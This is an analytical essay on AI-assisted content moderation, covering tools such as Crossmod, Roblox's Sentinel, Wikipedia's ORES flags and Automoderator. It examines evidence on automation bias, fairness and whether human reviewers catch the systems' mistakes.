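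Moderators need to know how often the tool is wrong in their own community to choose sensible conditions. Chandrasekharan, Gandhi and colleagues, who built Crossmod, had four moderators review comments from two large subreddits (*Crossmod*, 2019). The tool classified 86% of the comments correctly, with a recall above 87.5%. The moderators said they would have removed 95.3% of the comments it flagged, and 98.3% of those were still online.

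A precision of 95.3% is far above the 17% in the invented example, but it probably would not hold in an ordinary thread. If all three figures describe the same comments, at least 83% of those comments deserved removal. If V is the share that deserved removal, the tool missed at most 0.125V and wrongly flagged about 0.043V. These errors must add up to the 14% that it got wrong, so V is at least 0.83. No functioning community has a share that high, so either the test contained an unusually high share of bad comments or the figures come from different samples. In both cases, a moderator should expect lower precision on live comments. The 98.3% could mean that existing moderation misses a great deal, or that the four moderators were stricter in the test than they would be at work.

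According to a later talk announcement from the University of Illinois, a subreddit with over 14 million members was using Crossmod. Reddit now has its own tool, Rules Hub, with a similar division of labour. It uses a large language model to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a rule that moderators have written, as Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) explains. For each rule, moderators can have the software send suspected violations to their review queue, hide them until a moderator decides (which Reddit calls filtering), or remove them. They can test a rule on old posts before switching it on, and logs record why the system acted.

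By August 2026, moderators from more than 700 communities had tried the Rules Hub. Reddit offered it to newly created subreddits first and said it was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. Testing a rule on old posts is better than guessing at a threshold. Moderators can estimate the rule's precision by reading the posts it would have caught, but to estimate recall they would also have to read a sample of the posts it let through, which is more tedious and easier to skip.

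### Ranking conversations instead of flagging them

In *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions*, Schluger, Chang and colleagues (2022) describe a prototype they built for the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. It estimates the probability that the next comment in a conversation will be uncivil, and updates the estimate whenever somebody posts. It shows administrators a list of conversations, riskiest first, but takes no action against editors itself. Darker red marks higher risk, and an arrow shows the latest change. Clicking on a conversation opens the whole discussion, with a score beside each comment showing the risk at that point.

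A ranked list has no formal threshold, but the score of the last conversation administrators open is in effect the threshold for that day. It rises when they are busy and stop reading sooner. In a snapshot of 78 conversations, the top score was 0.776, the second 0.619 and the fourteenth 0.386. A tool set to act at 0.9 would not have acted on any of them, but an administrator could still use the list to decide where to start.

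Wikipedia's guidelines allow formal sanctions such as blocks only after an offence, so a high score can lead only to a mild measure, such as a reminder of the rules or a comment steering people back to the topic. The threshold for these measures can be low, though not zero. One administrator found friendly interventions ineffective because users assume that an administrator who appears is preparing to sanction them.

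Schluger and colleagues interviewed nine administrators, who tried the prototype on live discussions. Five found the scores and arrows useful for spotting conversations at risk. The researchers also had administrators read some conversations and form their own view before showing them the scores, which mostly matched. One administrator thought a score was too high because the angry user would probably quit before writing another comment. The general agreement is encouraging, but in these interviews the researchers did not check either the scores or the administrators' views against how the conversations ended.

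Five administrators wanted to know more about the people involved, such as their usernames, how long they had been on Wikipedia or what they had done before. The researchers advised caution, because if the tool tends to score some groups' comments too high, a running score for each person would give members of those groups worse reputations than they deserve. They also warned against using the tool to assign blame. The model learns which patterns come before incivility, not what causes it, so it cannot distinguish editors who provoke others while staying polite from the people they provoke, and an administrator still has to read a quarrel to find out who started it.

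### Patterns across many messages

Grooming means building a child's trust in order to exploit them, and it may happen without any single message breaking a rule. The gaming platform Roblox, whose users send about 6.1 billion chat messages a day, uses a system called Sentinel to look for it. Flagging single messages would be impractical at that scale, because even a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce about 610,000 wrong flags a day. Reading them at two minutes each would take more than 2,500 people working eight-hour shifts.

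Sentinel instead scores every message and flags users whose messages form a pattern, as Roblox (2025) explained when it released the code. It converts each message into an embedding and measures whether the embedding is closer to examples of harmless chat or to 13,000 examples from conversations that moderators had acted on for endangering children. It ignores messages that resemble neither. "Where are you from?" counts towards the risk, but asking it once does not get a user flagged.

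An average over all of a user's messages would hide a few dangerous ones among many harmless ones, so Sentinel measures skewness, which is high when a few values lie far above the rest. Skewness is the average cubed difference from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Suppose one user sends 95 messages scoring 0 and five scoring 1, while another sends 50 scoring 0 and 50 scoring 0.1. Both average 0.05, but the first user's skewness is about 4.1 and the second's is 0. If the first user sent twice as many messages in the same proportions, the skewness would still be about 4.1, so users do not look riskier merely because they talk more. Skewness alone would miss a user whose messages were half harmless and half dangerous, since that distribution is symmetrical. Sentinel therefore also flags users whose messages closely match the harmful examples overall.

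A flag only sends the case to trained analysts, many of them former CIA or FBI agents, who investigate and decide what to do. Roblox uses their decisions to update the examples. In the notes published with the code, Roblox (2025) says that Sentinel prioritizes finding true cases, "even at the cost of some false positives". This follows from the review rule, because missing a case of grooming is so much worse than wasting a review that even a small probability of grooming justifies a review.

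In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped Roblox send about 1,200 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation that passes them to the police. Roblox attributes 35% of the cases it detected to this approach. It does not say how many flags its analysts dismissed, so outsiders cannot calculate the system's precision or the time spent on each case. Roblox also had reason to present the system favourably, because it was facing lawsuits over child safety when it released the code, as The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025) reported.

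Version 2.0 of Sentinel, which Roblox developed with ROOST, a group that distributes open safety tools, lets teams at other platforms test the system on their own labelled cases. It also lets reviewers see what led to a flag, so they no longer have to search weeks of chat for the few messages behind it.

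## How flags changed moderators' decisions on Wikipedia

Volunteers review recent changes to Wikipedia's articles and undo, or revert, harmful ones. Ordinary editors do most of this work, so "moderator" here means anyone who reviews other people's edits. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021) studied how coloured flags changed moderators' decisions on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. The system only flagged edits, and a person decided whether to revert them.

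### The damage score and the coloured flags

The flags came from ORES, a service of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. One of its models estimated the probability that an edit was damaging. It learned from past edits that volunteers had labelled and from edits by established editors, which the developers assumed were harmless. The labelling tool hid details such as whether the author had an account, so the volunteers could not hold them against the author.

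A separate model estimated whether an editor had acted in good faith, since a clumsy newcomer and a vandal call for different responses. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence aims to make Wikipedia friendlier and better* (2015) reported an early hope that software could prompt a reviewer to send the editor a message. In *ORES* (2019), Halfaker and Geiger wanted volunteers to be able to criticise and revise the models as freely as they do articles. Halfaker helped to evaluate a system he had helped to build, and the Foundation paid for part of the evaluation, though some of the results count against the system.

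A tool called RCFilters turned the scores into coloured dots beside the edits on Wikipedia's "Recent Changes" page.

| Flag | Label | Trade-off | Shown by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | "maybe damaging" | high recall, low precision | no |
| Orange | "likely damaging" | lower recall, higher precision | yes |
| Red | "very likely damaging" | highest precision | yes |

The page also showed whether an editor had an account, because unregistered editors appeared under an internet address. Registered editors with no user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile, had a red link instead of a blue one. An internet address and a red link are both signs of a newcomer, and newcomers break the rules more often. A guide for Wikipedia's vandal fighters advises them to "consider the source". But an unregistered editor who makes a good edit then faces the same suspicion as a vandal. TeBlunthuis and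 colleagues, following the philosopher Paul de Laat, call such people overprofiled, meaning that moderators scrutinise them more than their conduct warrants because of a visible trait.

### Edits on either side of a threshold

Moderators would revert flagged edits more often even if they ignored the flags, because flagged edits are worse on average. The researchers therefore looked only at edits whose scores lay within 0.03 of a threshold. If the threshold is 0.60, edits scoring 0.599 and 0.601 are almost equally likely to be damaging, but only the second gets a flag. If moderators revert far more of the edits just above the threshold than just below it, the flag is the likely cause. Economists use this method, called regression discontinuity, to study questions such as the effect of barely passing an exam.

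For each threshold, the researchers fitted the equation

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w + a × d + F × (τ + b × d),

where p is the probability of a revert, d is the distance of the score from the threshold, and F is 1 for flagged edits and 0 for the rest. The constant w differs between language editions, and a and b let the probability rise with the score at different rates on the two sides. The effect of the flag is τ. For the yellow flag it was 1.23, which multiplies the odds of a revert by e^1.23, or about 3.4. Starting from a probability of 5.6%, that gives about 17%.

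The researchers counted an edit as reverted only if someone other than its author restored an earlier version of the page within 48 hours. They analysed a weighted sample drawn from about 14.2 million edits near the yellow threshold, 2.3 million near the orange one and 395,000 near the red one.

The method fails if editors can keep their edits' scores just below a threshold, which is unlikely here, or if something other than the flag also changes at that threshold. On some language editions, bots automatically reverted edits that crossed the red threshold, so the red results mix human decisions with automated ones.

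### How far decisions moved

These are the model's estimates for English Wikipedia of how often moderators reverted edits on each side of a threshold.

| Flag | Editors | Just below | Just above | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | All | about 6% | about 17% | 12 |
| Yellow | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% | 5.7 |
| Yellow | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% | 9.7 |
| Yellow | Registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% | 12.5 |
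| Yellow | Registered, with user page | 4.0% | 7.4% | 3.4 |
| Orange | All | about 25% | about 47% | 22 |
| Orange | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% | 16.7 |
| Orange | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% | 29.0 |
| Red | All | about 73% | about 80% | 7 |

Moderators were nearly twice as likely to revert an edit flagged with an orange dot as one of almost the same quality without it, even though they were free to ignore the flag.

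The yellow results are harder to trust. RCFilters hid yellow flags unless a moderator switched them on, so either enough moderators did so to triple the revert rate or something else raised it at the same score. The figures are also inconsistent. Every editor is either registered or unregistered, so the rise for all editors should fall between the rises for the two groups, but it is 12 points, more than either group's rise (5.7 and 9.7). Either the model fits poorly there or the mix of editors changes at the threshold, which would undermine the comparison. The orange figures are consistent, and imply that unregistered editors made about half of the English edits near that threshold.

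### Whose edits moderators reverted

Near the orange threshold, moderators reverted unflagged edits by unregistered editors more than twice as often as unflagged edits by registered ones. The orange flag narrowed this gap from 18 percentage points to under 6, and the yellow flag narrowed the gap at its threshold from about 9 points to 5. The red flag seems to have widened the gap slightly, though the bots make that result doubtful.

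This supports the idea that flags can reduce overprofiling. But the gap narrowed only because moderators reverted registered editors much more often. Unregistered editors also fared worse with a flag than without one, so the narrower gap is an improvement only if the extra reverts were deserved.

The results for user pages were the opposite. Just below the yellow threshold, registered editors without a user page faced almost the same risk of a revert as those with one. Just above it, they faced more than twice the risk, and the gap grew from 1.6 percentage points to 10.7. At this threshold, the extra scrutiny of registered editors fell mainly on those who looked new. The researchers found no reliable difference for the orange and red flags, but they had limited data, as registered editors with user pages made about 26,000 of the edits near the orange threshold and only 687 of those near the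 red one.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that moderators may not have overprofiled editors without user pages in the first place, or that flags replace some signals and reinforce others. A moderator who sees a yellow dot next to a red name may take each as confirmation of the other. This could do serious harm, because many of the edits around the yellow threshold come from well-meaning newcomers, and earlier research suggests that newcomers are less likely to stay if others undo their first edits.

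### Reverts that somebody else undid

The researchers used the community's own judgement to test whether the additional reverts were mistakes, counting a revert as controversial if someone other than the edit's author or the reverter undid it. For unregistered editors, the share of reverts that were controversial fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the orange threshold and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the red one. The orange result is uncertain because the estimated range for English Wikipedia runs from a fall of 0.55 percentage points to a rise of 0.27. The yellow flag had no clear effect, and neither did any flag for editors without user pages. The researchers could not establish whether the effect differed between overprofiled editors and others.

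The researchers take the fall in the share of reverts that were undone as evidence that flags lowered the false-positive rate of the whole process, tool and moderators together, but this doesn't follow, because that share measures precision. The false-positive rate is the share of good edits that moderators revert. Of 1,000 edits by unregistered editors just below the orange threshold, moderators reverted 335, and a third editor undid about 10 of those reverts. Of 1,000 just above it, moderators reverted 502, and a third editor undid about 14. Both sets contain nearly the same number of good edits, so by the researchers' own measure, an orange flag made a wrongful revert over a third more likely, even though a smaller share of reverts were wrongful. Near the red threshold, where unregistered editors made 94% of the edits, the number of undone reverts barely changes (about 24 and 23, using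 the revert rates for all editors).

Controversial reverts are an incomplete measure of mistakes. Many wrongful reverts stand because nobody reviews them, and a third editor who saw the same flag may have been more willing to let a revert stand.

### Attention or deference

One explanation for these results is that flags drew moderators' attention to particular edits. Volunteers cannot read every edit, so they may have opened the flagged ones, judged them on their merits and missed equally bad edits just below the threshold. Moderators had usually given registered editors little scrutiny, which would explain why flags had the largest effect on decisions about their edits. If this is right, about 22 in every 100 edits just below the orange threshold were bad edits that moderators missed.

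The other explanation is that moderators deferred to the flag. They may have read edits on both sides of the threshold and used the orange dot to decide the doubtful ones, consistent with automation bias. Moderators already distrusted unregistered editors, so a flag would have added less to their suspicion. On this view, moderators would have left the same 22 edits in every 100 alone without the flag.

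The data are not enough to distinguish these explanations, because they include which edits moderators reverted but not which ones they opened or how long they spent on them. The low share of controversial reverts slightly favours the attention explanation. A better test would hide the flags from randomly chosen moderators, then have experienced editors judge the same edits without seeing the author, the score or the outcome.

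The design also doesn't show whether flags increased reverts overall. Moderators may have spent time on flagged edits that they would otherwise have spent on edits just below the threshold, so part of the jump may be a shift in reverts rather than an increase. The researchers tried to compare the periods before and after ORES arrived, but the number of reverts varied too much over time.

Whichever explanation is right, nearly identical edits had very different odds of being reverted depending on which side of an arbitrary threshold they fell. That is unfair in the sense that similar cases should be treated alike. TeBlunthuis and colleagues question whether designers should use thresholds for flags at all, and point to Huggle, an anti-vandalism tool that sorts edits by risk so that moderators review the riskiest first.

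### A fair prediction and a fair decision

The researchers tested ORES for bias by checking whether it was equally well calibrated for each group. In a calibrated model, about 60% of the edits that score 0.6 are damaging, whoever made them. ORES was biased against unregistered editors and, to a lesser extent, editors without user pages, because it overestimated how often their edits were damaging.

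A biased prediction can still lead to a more equal decision because moderators were already biased. They could see who had an account and acted on it before any flag appeared. How an editor is treated depends on the combined effect of the tool's bias, the moderator's bias and the way the moderator uses the tool.

In an invented example, a group of unregistered editors and a group of registered editors each make 100 edits of the same quality. Without flags, moderators revert 33.5% of the unregistered editors' edits and 15.5% of the registered editors' edits, a gap of 18 points. These are the rates found just below the orange threshold. The biased tool then flags 60 of the unregistered editors' edits and 40 of the registered editors' edits, and each flag raises the revert rate by as much as in the study.

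- Unregistered editors: 33.5 + 0.6 × 16.7 = 43.5 reverts.
- Registered editors: 15.5 + 0.4 × 29.0 = 27.1 reverts.

The gap between unregistered and registered editors narrows to 16.4 points, even though the tool is unfair to unregistered editors. It would widen only if the tool flagged their edits more than about 1.7 times (29.0 ÷ 16.7) as often as equally good edits by registered editors. A platform would miss this effect if it tested only its model's fairness or assumed that a fair model would make its moderators fair.

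ORES overestimated the damage that unregistered editors did, so at any given score their edits were better on average than those of registered editors. Moderators still reverted unflagged edits by unregistered editors twice as often, probably because they scrutinized them more, since the quality of the edits cannot explain the difference. The bias in ORES could account for some of the narrowing of this gap among flagged edits, because moderators who read those edits would have found fewer by unregistered editors that deserved a revert. Because of this bias, equal revert rates at equal scores would still be unfair to unregistered editors.

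### Models trained on reverts

The Foundation has since replaced ORES with a new service, Lift Wing, which still runs the old models. The Foundation is now developing a family of models called Revert Risk, which estimate whether other editors will revert an edit. In September 2023 Halfaker objected on a Wikimedia mailing list that a revert is a poor sign of damage, and that the new models would no longer distinguish vandalism from honest mistakes. Chris (2023), from the team that runs the models, replied to another participant that separate models for each language edition covered only about 33 of 330 wikis, while a general model could serve them all. A colleague added that most of the old models had never been retrained.

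Wider coverage is a benefit, but the flagging study strengthens Halfaker's objection. If an orange flag nearly doubles the revert rate for edits of equal quality, the record of past reverts partly reflects where ORES's thresholds were set. A model trained on that record will learn some of the thresholds' effect as if it were a difference between the edits themselves. It may also learn moderators' suspicion of unregistered editors, which the ORES labelling tool had kept out of the labels by hiding who made each edit.

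In *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023), Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues tried to limit that suspicion. They built a model covering 47 languages and trained one version only on edits made by unregistered users in the first half of 2022, so that version could not learn that having no account makes a revert more likely. They also left out edits by bots and any reverts in "edit wars" that the next edit had reverted. They report that their system is more accurate than ORES and less biased. However, if moderators wrongly reverted some good edits by unregistered users, the model still learns those mistakes.

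Volunteers could check for this with their own test data. *Wikibench* (2024) describes a system in which Wikipedia editors label the examples used to evaluate a model and can record where they disagree or are unsure. The log of a revert doesn't include such disagreement, only that somebody undid the edit.

In *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters*, a task on Phabricator, the Foundation's public task tracker, staff proposed replacing three flags with one. Its threshold would be 0.95 everywhere because separate thresholds would be hard to maintain. A later plan on Phabricator instead sets a threshold for each language edition, starting with Thai, and covers Wikipedias that never had the damage model. The Foundation expects moderators there to review more edits. An increase would show that moderators use the flags, but not that their decisions are right.

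Moderators notice when flags fail badly. In the summer of 2023, around the time of the move to Lift Wing, the Finnish Wikipedia's list of recent changes began labelling nearly every edit "very likely bad faith", and users reported the problem, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. A model that is slightly too harsh on one group would be much harder to spot.

### Automatic reverting

Bots have reverted obvious vandalism on some Wikipedias for years, but each depended on a volunteer with the skills to maintain it. The Wikimedia Foundation now offers a shared tool, Automoderator, which reverts an edit without human review if the edit's Revert Risk score is high enough. Lo and Walton (2024) explain in *Automoderator as an Example of Community-Driven Development* that each language edition must ask for the tool. The edition's administrators can switch it off at any time, and editors can see its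 estimated false-positive rate on a dashboard. Before adopting it, they could compare its decisions with their own on a spreadsheet of edits.

Ukrainian Wikipedia turned Automoderator off after reviewing its false positives, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Announce multilingual revert risk model for Automoderator at wikis already using Automoderator*. Eight other editions, including the Spanish, Chinese and Turkish ones, were still using it in late 2025. The Wikimedia Foundation was about to offer six of the eight a multilingual model that let administrators choose any threshold from 0.85 to 1, but it postponed the release until 2026. It advised administrators to start with a high threshold, such as 0.99, and lower it as they measured the errors. If the score were a true probability, a threshold of 0.99 would mean counting a wrongful revert as 99 times as bad as failing to revert a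 bad edit, and 0.85 would mean counting it as nearly six times as bad.

When software reverts edits automatically, a moderator's view of the author no longer affects the decision, so any remaining bias against unregistered editors must come from the model, its threshold or the people who check its work afterwards. This makes the bias easier to measure. But nobody reads an edit before the software reverts it, so a good edit that the model scores too high stays reverted until somebody notices.

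Since November 2025, English Wikipedia has shown unregistered editors under a temporary account name such as "~2025-01234-78" instead of an internet address (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025, *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends*). The Wikimedia Foundation compared 30 days before and after the change on English Wikipedia and three other large wikis, and found no significant difference in the share of edits by people without accounts (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis*). The new names still mark the editor as unregistered, so moderators can still treat these editors with more suspicion. But the 2021 results may not carry over, because they come from moderators who saw an address, and a name that looks more like an account may seem less suspicious.

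## Whether reviewers catch the system's mistakes

The Wikipedia study found that flags changed moderators' decisions, but it could not show whether moderators told good flags from bad ones. Few experiments that can test this involve moderators, so much of the evidence comes from people checking other things.

### Accepting bad advice and dismissing good advice

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, distinguishes two mistakes that automation bias causes: errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system raised no alert. A moderator who reviews only flagged content will miss every violation that the tool misses, however carefully they read what it flags.

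The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, makes people dismiss good advice. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which people trusted an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, even if it made fewer mistakes than they did. False alarms often have this effect, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how language models use security software. This is a particular risk in moderation because most flags for a rare offence are wrong. A moderator who has just cleared ten innocent accounts may clear the eleventh without reading it. With a very accurate tool, the risk is too much trust, since a moderator who has confirmed forty correct flags has little reason to study the next one.

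Beck and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which time pressure made people rely more on a suggestion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that requiring human approval of every decision leads to rubber-stamping when the volume is high. A quota also rewards moderators for giving whichever answer the interface makes quicker. If they can confirm a flag with one click but must write a reason to overrule it, the quota favours confirming.

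Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this extra effort on 2,784 people recruited online, who checked carbon dioxide figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct the figures they marked as wrong accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to mark them. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers measured, and sceptics caught more errors. A platform could reduce the imbalance in effort by asking for a reason whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends.

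*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) measured over-acceptance among people doing a real review job. Five company reviewers checked AI-generated video ads while software pointed out possible faults. The software's reports of faults in how an ad showed the product had a precision of 0.46, judged against labels from people who had not seen its output. The reviewers accepted 75% of these reports. If both figures describe the same reports, then 54 of every 100 were wrong. Even if the reviewers accepted all 46 correct reports, they also accepted at least 29 wrong ones, so they rejected at most 25 of the 54 wrong reports, or 46%. In the earlier example of a million accounts, reviewers had to reject about 98%.

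The people who worked without the software may have missed some faults, so some of the reports counted as wrong may have been correct. The same uncertainty applies to Wikipedia, where flags could have improved moderators' attention or replaced their judgement.

Professionals may do better than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested online crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, while all four that found no bias tested experts on tasks like their own work. Experienced moderators know their work as the experts did, but moderators with a quota have an incentive to finish quickly, as crowdworkers do.

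### When adding a person makes decisions worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together. The paper reports results as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, to compare experiments that used different scales. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

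People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI alone was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two experiments, with the same design and equally accurate AI, that show this difference.

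| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Participants judging hotel reviews wrongly changed more of the AI's answers than they corrected, for a net loss of 4 correct answers in every 100. Those classifying birds corrected at least 17 of the 27 mistakes the AI made in every 100 answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

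The requirement gets stricter as the tool improves. Suppose a tool is right in a share a of cases, and a reviewer overturns a share c of its wrong decisions and a share w of its right ones. Review repairs c × (1 − a) of all cases and spoils w × a, so it raises accuracy only if

c ÷ w > a ÷ (1 − a).

If a system is 73% accurate, a reviewer improves accuracy only if they are more than 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. If it is 95% accurate, they must be more than 19 times as likely. Several platforms now say that their systems make fewer mistakes than their reviewers. If they are right, letting a reviewer overrule any decision may well lower accuracy.

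Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, however. If a wrongful ban is nine times as bad as a missed offender, and 95% of proposed bans are correct, a reviewer does more good than harm if they are more than about 2.1 times (19 ÷ 9) as likely to overturn a wrongful ban as a correct one. Review can therefore be worth having even if it slightly lowers accuracy, as long as it mostly stops serious mistakes.

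The results of the 106 experiments varied greatly. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, so the experiments provide little evidence about other ways of dividing the work. They also predate the language models that platforms now use. If those models have overtaken reviewers on more tasks, losses like those seen with hotel reviews would be more common now.

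### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Policymakers who require oversight rarely cite evidence that it works, and he argues that it mostly doesn't work. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overruled a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, which raised detention rates. They also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

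Green's larger objection is that such rules legitimise bad tools. Officials who doubt an algorithm can adopt it anyway because a person will check it, and when it fails, the blame falls on that person instead of on whoever chose the algorithm. He argues that if officials trust a tool so little that they want staff to overrule it often, they should improve it or stop using it. He would make agencies justify each tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

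This is a strong argument against assuming that review helps, but a less convincing one that reviewers generally cannot help. Green himself cites child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the meta-analysis found clear gains where people were better than the AI at the task. Volunteer moderators may well be better than a general model at recognising a joke in their own community, but worse at spotting yet another variant of a common scam. A platform would need to test its reviewers on each kind of decision, which is close to what Green asks of governments.

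### Reviewers' own biases

People also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the tool. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review site where users vote on such cases. They took 100 real disputes and made versions in which one side's statement contained an extra detail, such as "This is the platform's rule", while trying to leave the core facts unchanged. Fifty lay participants each judged 70 disputes, choosing which side to support on a five-point scale. Half of the participants also saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI, but that the researchers had written using the verdicts of Dianping's users.

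When participants saw no suggestions, five kinds of detail made them more likely to support the business: an appeal to the rules, a threat, an offer or request for compensation, technical language and extra length. Mentioning compensation had one of the largest effects, raising the share who chose "support the merchant" by 15.5 percentage points. Extra length helped the business even when it was in the customer's complaint, because participants read the added text as emotional or irrelevant.

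The suggestions weakened four of these biases but strengthened the effect of appeals to the rules. They also made participants favour a side that cited a link, even though the link led to no content. One participant assumed that the AI had checked the link. As with ORES and user pages on Wikipedia, the advice reduced some biases and reinforced others.

Li and colleagues tested ten kinds of detail, and of the five biases they found, only those for threats and compensation would clearly survive a strict correction for so many tests. An offer of compensation may be a fair reason to think better of a business, so not every shift was necessarily a mistake. Because the researchers wrote only good suggestions, the study cannot show whether participants would have noticed bad ones.

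### Choosing in advance where the model may act

If people judge single cases poorly under pressure, they might do better by deciding beforehand which cases to leave to the model. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested this with 240 crowdworkers and a model that detects abusive comments. Participants searched a collection of comments and chose keywords for which the model seemed reliable. The system then reported a comment only if it contained a chosen keyword and the model classified it as abusive. If the keyword was "idiot", for instance, the system would not report "I felt like an idiot" as long as the model correctly classified it as not abusive.

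Participants' rules had higher precision than the model alone, both on Wikipedia comments similar to its training data and on unfamiliar Reddit comments. They also outperformed plain keyword rules, which report every comment containing the word, on Wikipedia but not on Reddit, because the model was much less accurate there. Showing participants which words the model relied on did not help, and on Reddit a general list of those words led to lower precision than plain keyword rules.

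This approach uses human judgement once per rule, which suits a large volume of minor decisions better than reading every comment. But a mistake in a rule affects every matching comment, and the study did not measure how much abuse fell outside the rules. Moderators might choose better rules than crowdworkers, and they have reason to want some control. When Lai and colleagues let a version of the model report comments on a subreddit without such rules, the moderators asked them to switch it off because it produced too many false positives.

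Moderators also differ in what they are willing to delegate. In *Creating Group Rules with AI*, Nayak, Shahid and colleagues (2026) had 20 administrators of WhatsApp groups in India draft rules with a chatbot and respond to mock-ups of AI moderation. Those who ran large, formal groups welcomed the help, while those who ran groups of friends or relatives mostly found it unnecessary or disruptive. The study recorded preferences and did not test whether the administrators caught errors.

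### Sending disputed cases to a panel

Moderators often disagree with one another without knowing it, since usually only one of them handles a case. In one earlier study, pairs of moderators disagreed on 23% of comments. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built a system that predicts how each member of a team would rule on a comment and recommends some comments for a vote. Moderators cannot see how others voted until they have voted themselves.

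The researchers first used 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. They trained the model on three quarters of the comments and simulated the system on the 15% set aside for testing. One randomly chosen rater made the initial decision. If the comment went to a panel, a second rater gave an opinion and a third broke any tie. The researchers counted a decision as consistent if it matched the majority of all five raters. The best method for choosing which comments went to a panel picked those where the initial decision differed from the model's predicted majority. Sending just over 30% of comments to a panel in this way was nearly as good as sending all of them.

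Choosing the comments most likely to divide people for panel review did not improve consistency, because when a team splits almost evenly, a panel of three is nearly as likely to side with the minority as with the majority. The panels still revealed disagreements, which can lead a team to clarify a rule.

A more realistic test used a civility rule from r/ChangeMyView, a debate forum on Reddit, and training data with only one decision per comment, as in a real moderation log. In this test, 60% of comments had to go to a panel to get nearly the same benefit. The model was 62% accurate at predicting whether people would disagree, about the same as the human raters.

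Six moderators then tried Venire on real comments. Three said that its predictions did not sway their view of a comment, though most used them to decide whether to start a panel. One said that when they were unsure and the model was confident, "I would probably just go with what the model predicts." Such deference would introduce automation bias into a system designed to support human judgement.

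Venire is also better at checking decisions that depart from the majority view than decisions that follow it. It prompts a moderator to consider a panel if most colleagues would probably decide differently, so a moderator who makes the same mistake as most of the team gets no prompt. Its test of success has the same limitation, because a decision that matches the majority's is consistent but may still be wrong.

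### Explanations, and judging before seeing the score

Habib and colleagues hoped that seeing the reasons for a score would help administrators overrule it, but the evidence for this is weak. Explanations made no significant difference in the meta-analysis, and Green cites studies in which they increased people's trust in wrong answers. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations seem to help when checking them is much easier than doing the task alone.

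Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested explanations on 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with the general text of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the offending words marked and labelled, for instance as the target or the dehumanising comparison. The general text made no difference to speed. The marked words cut the average time per post, 18.14 seconds, by 1.34 seconds (7.4%), and accuracy did not change significantly.

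Calabrese and colleagues planted mistakes in each set of posts, so that 10% broke no rule and another 10% carried a wrong explanation. Overall accuracy reveals little, because a moderator who confirmed every post as a violation would have been right 90% of the time. Measured separately, accuracy on each of these two groups did not change significantly when moderators saw explanations. So explanations made professionals faster without making them noticeably worse or better at catching errors. A queue in which nine flags in ten are right is also much easier to review than one in which most are wrong.

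A comparable experiment with working moderators and current language models does not seem to exist yet. In the closest study, *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), 450 ordinary users were asked to report illegal posts and choose the German law that each one broke. One group saw a single recommendation with a reason, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no help. Each participant with help received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another. When the advice was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right law more often than those who saw a single recommendation. The single recommendation sped up decisions when it was correct, but it did not improve the reasons users wrote in their reports and sometimes made them worse.

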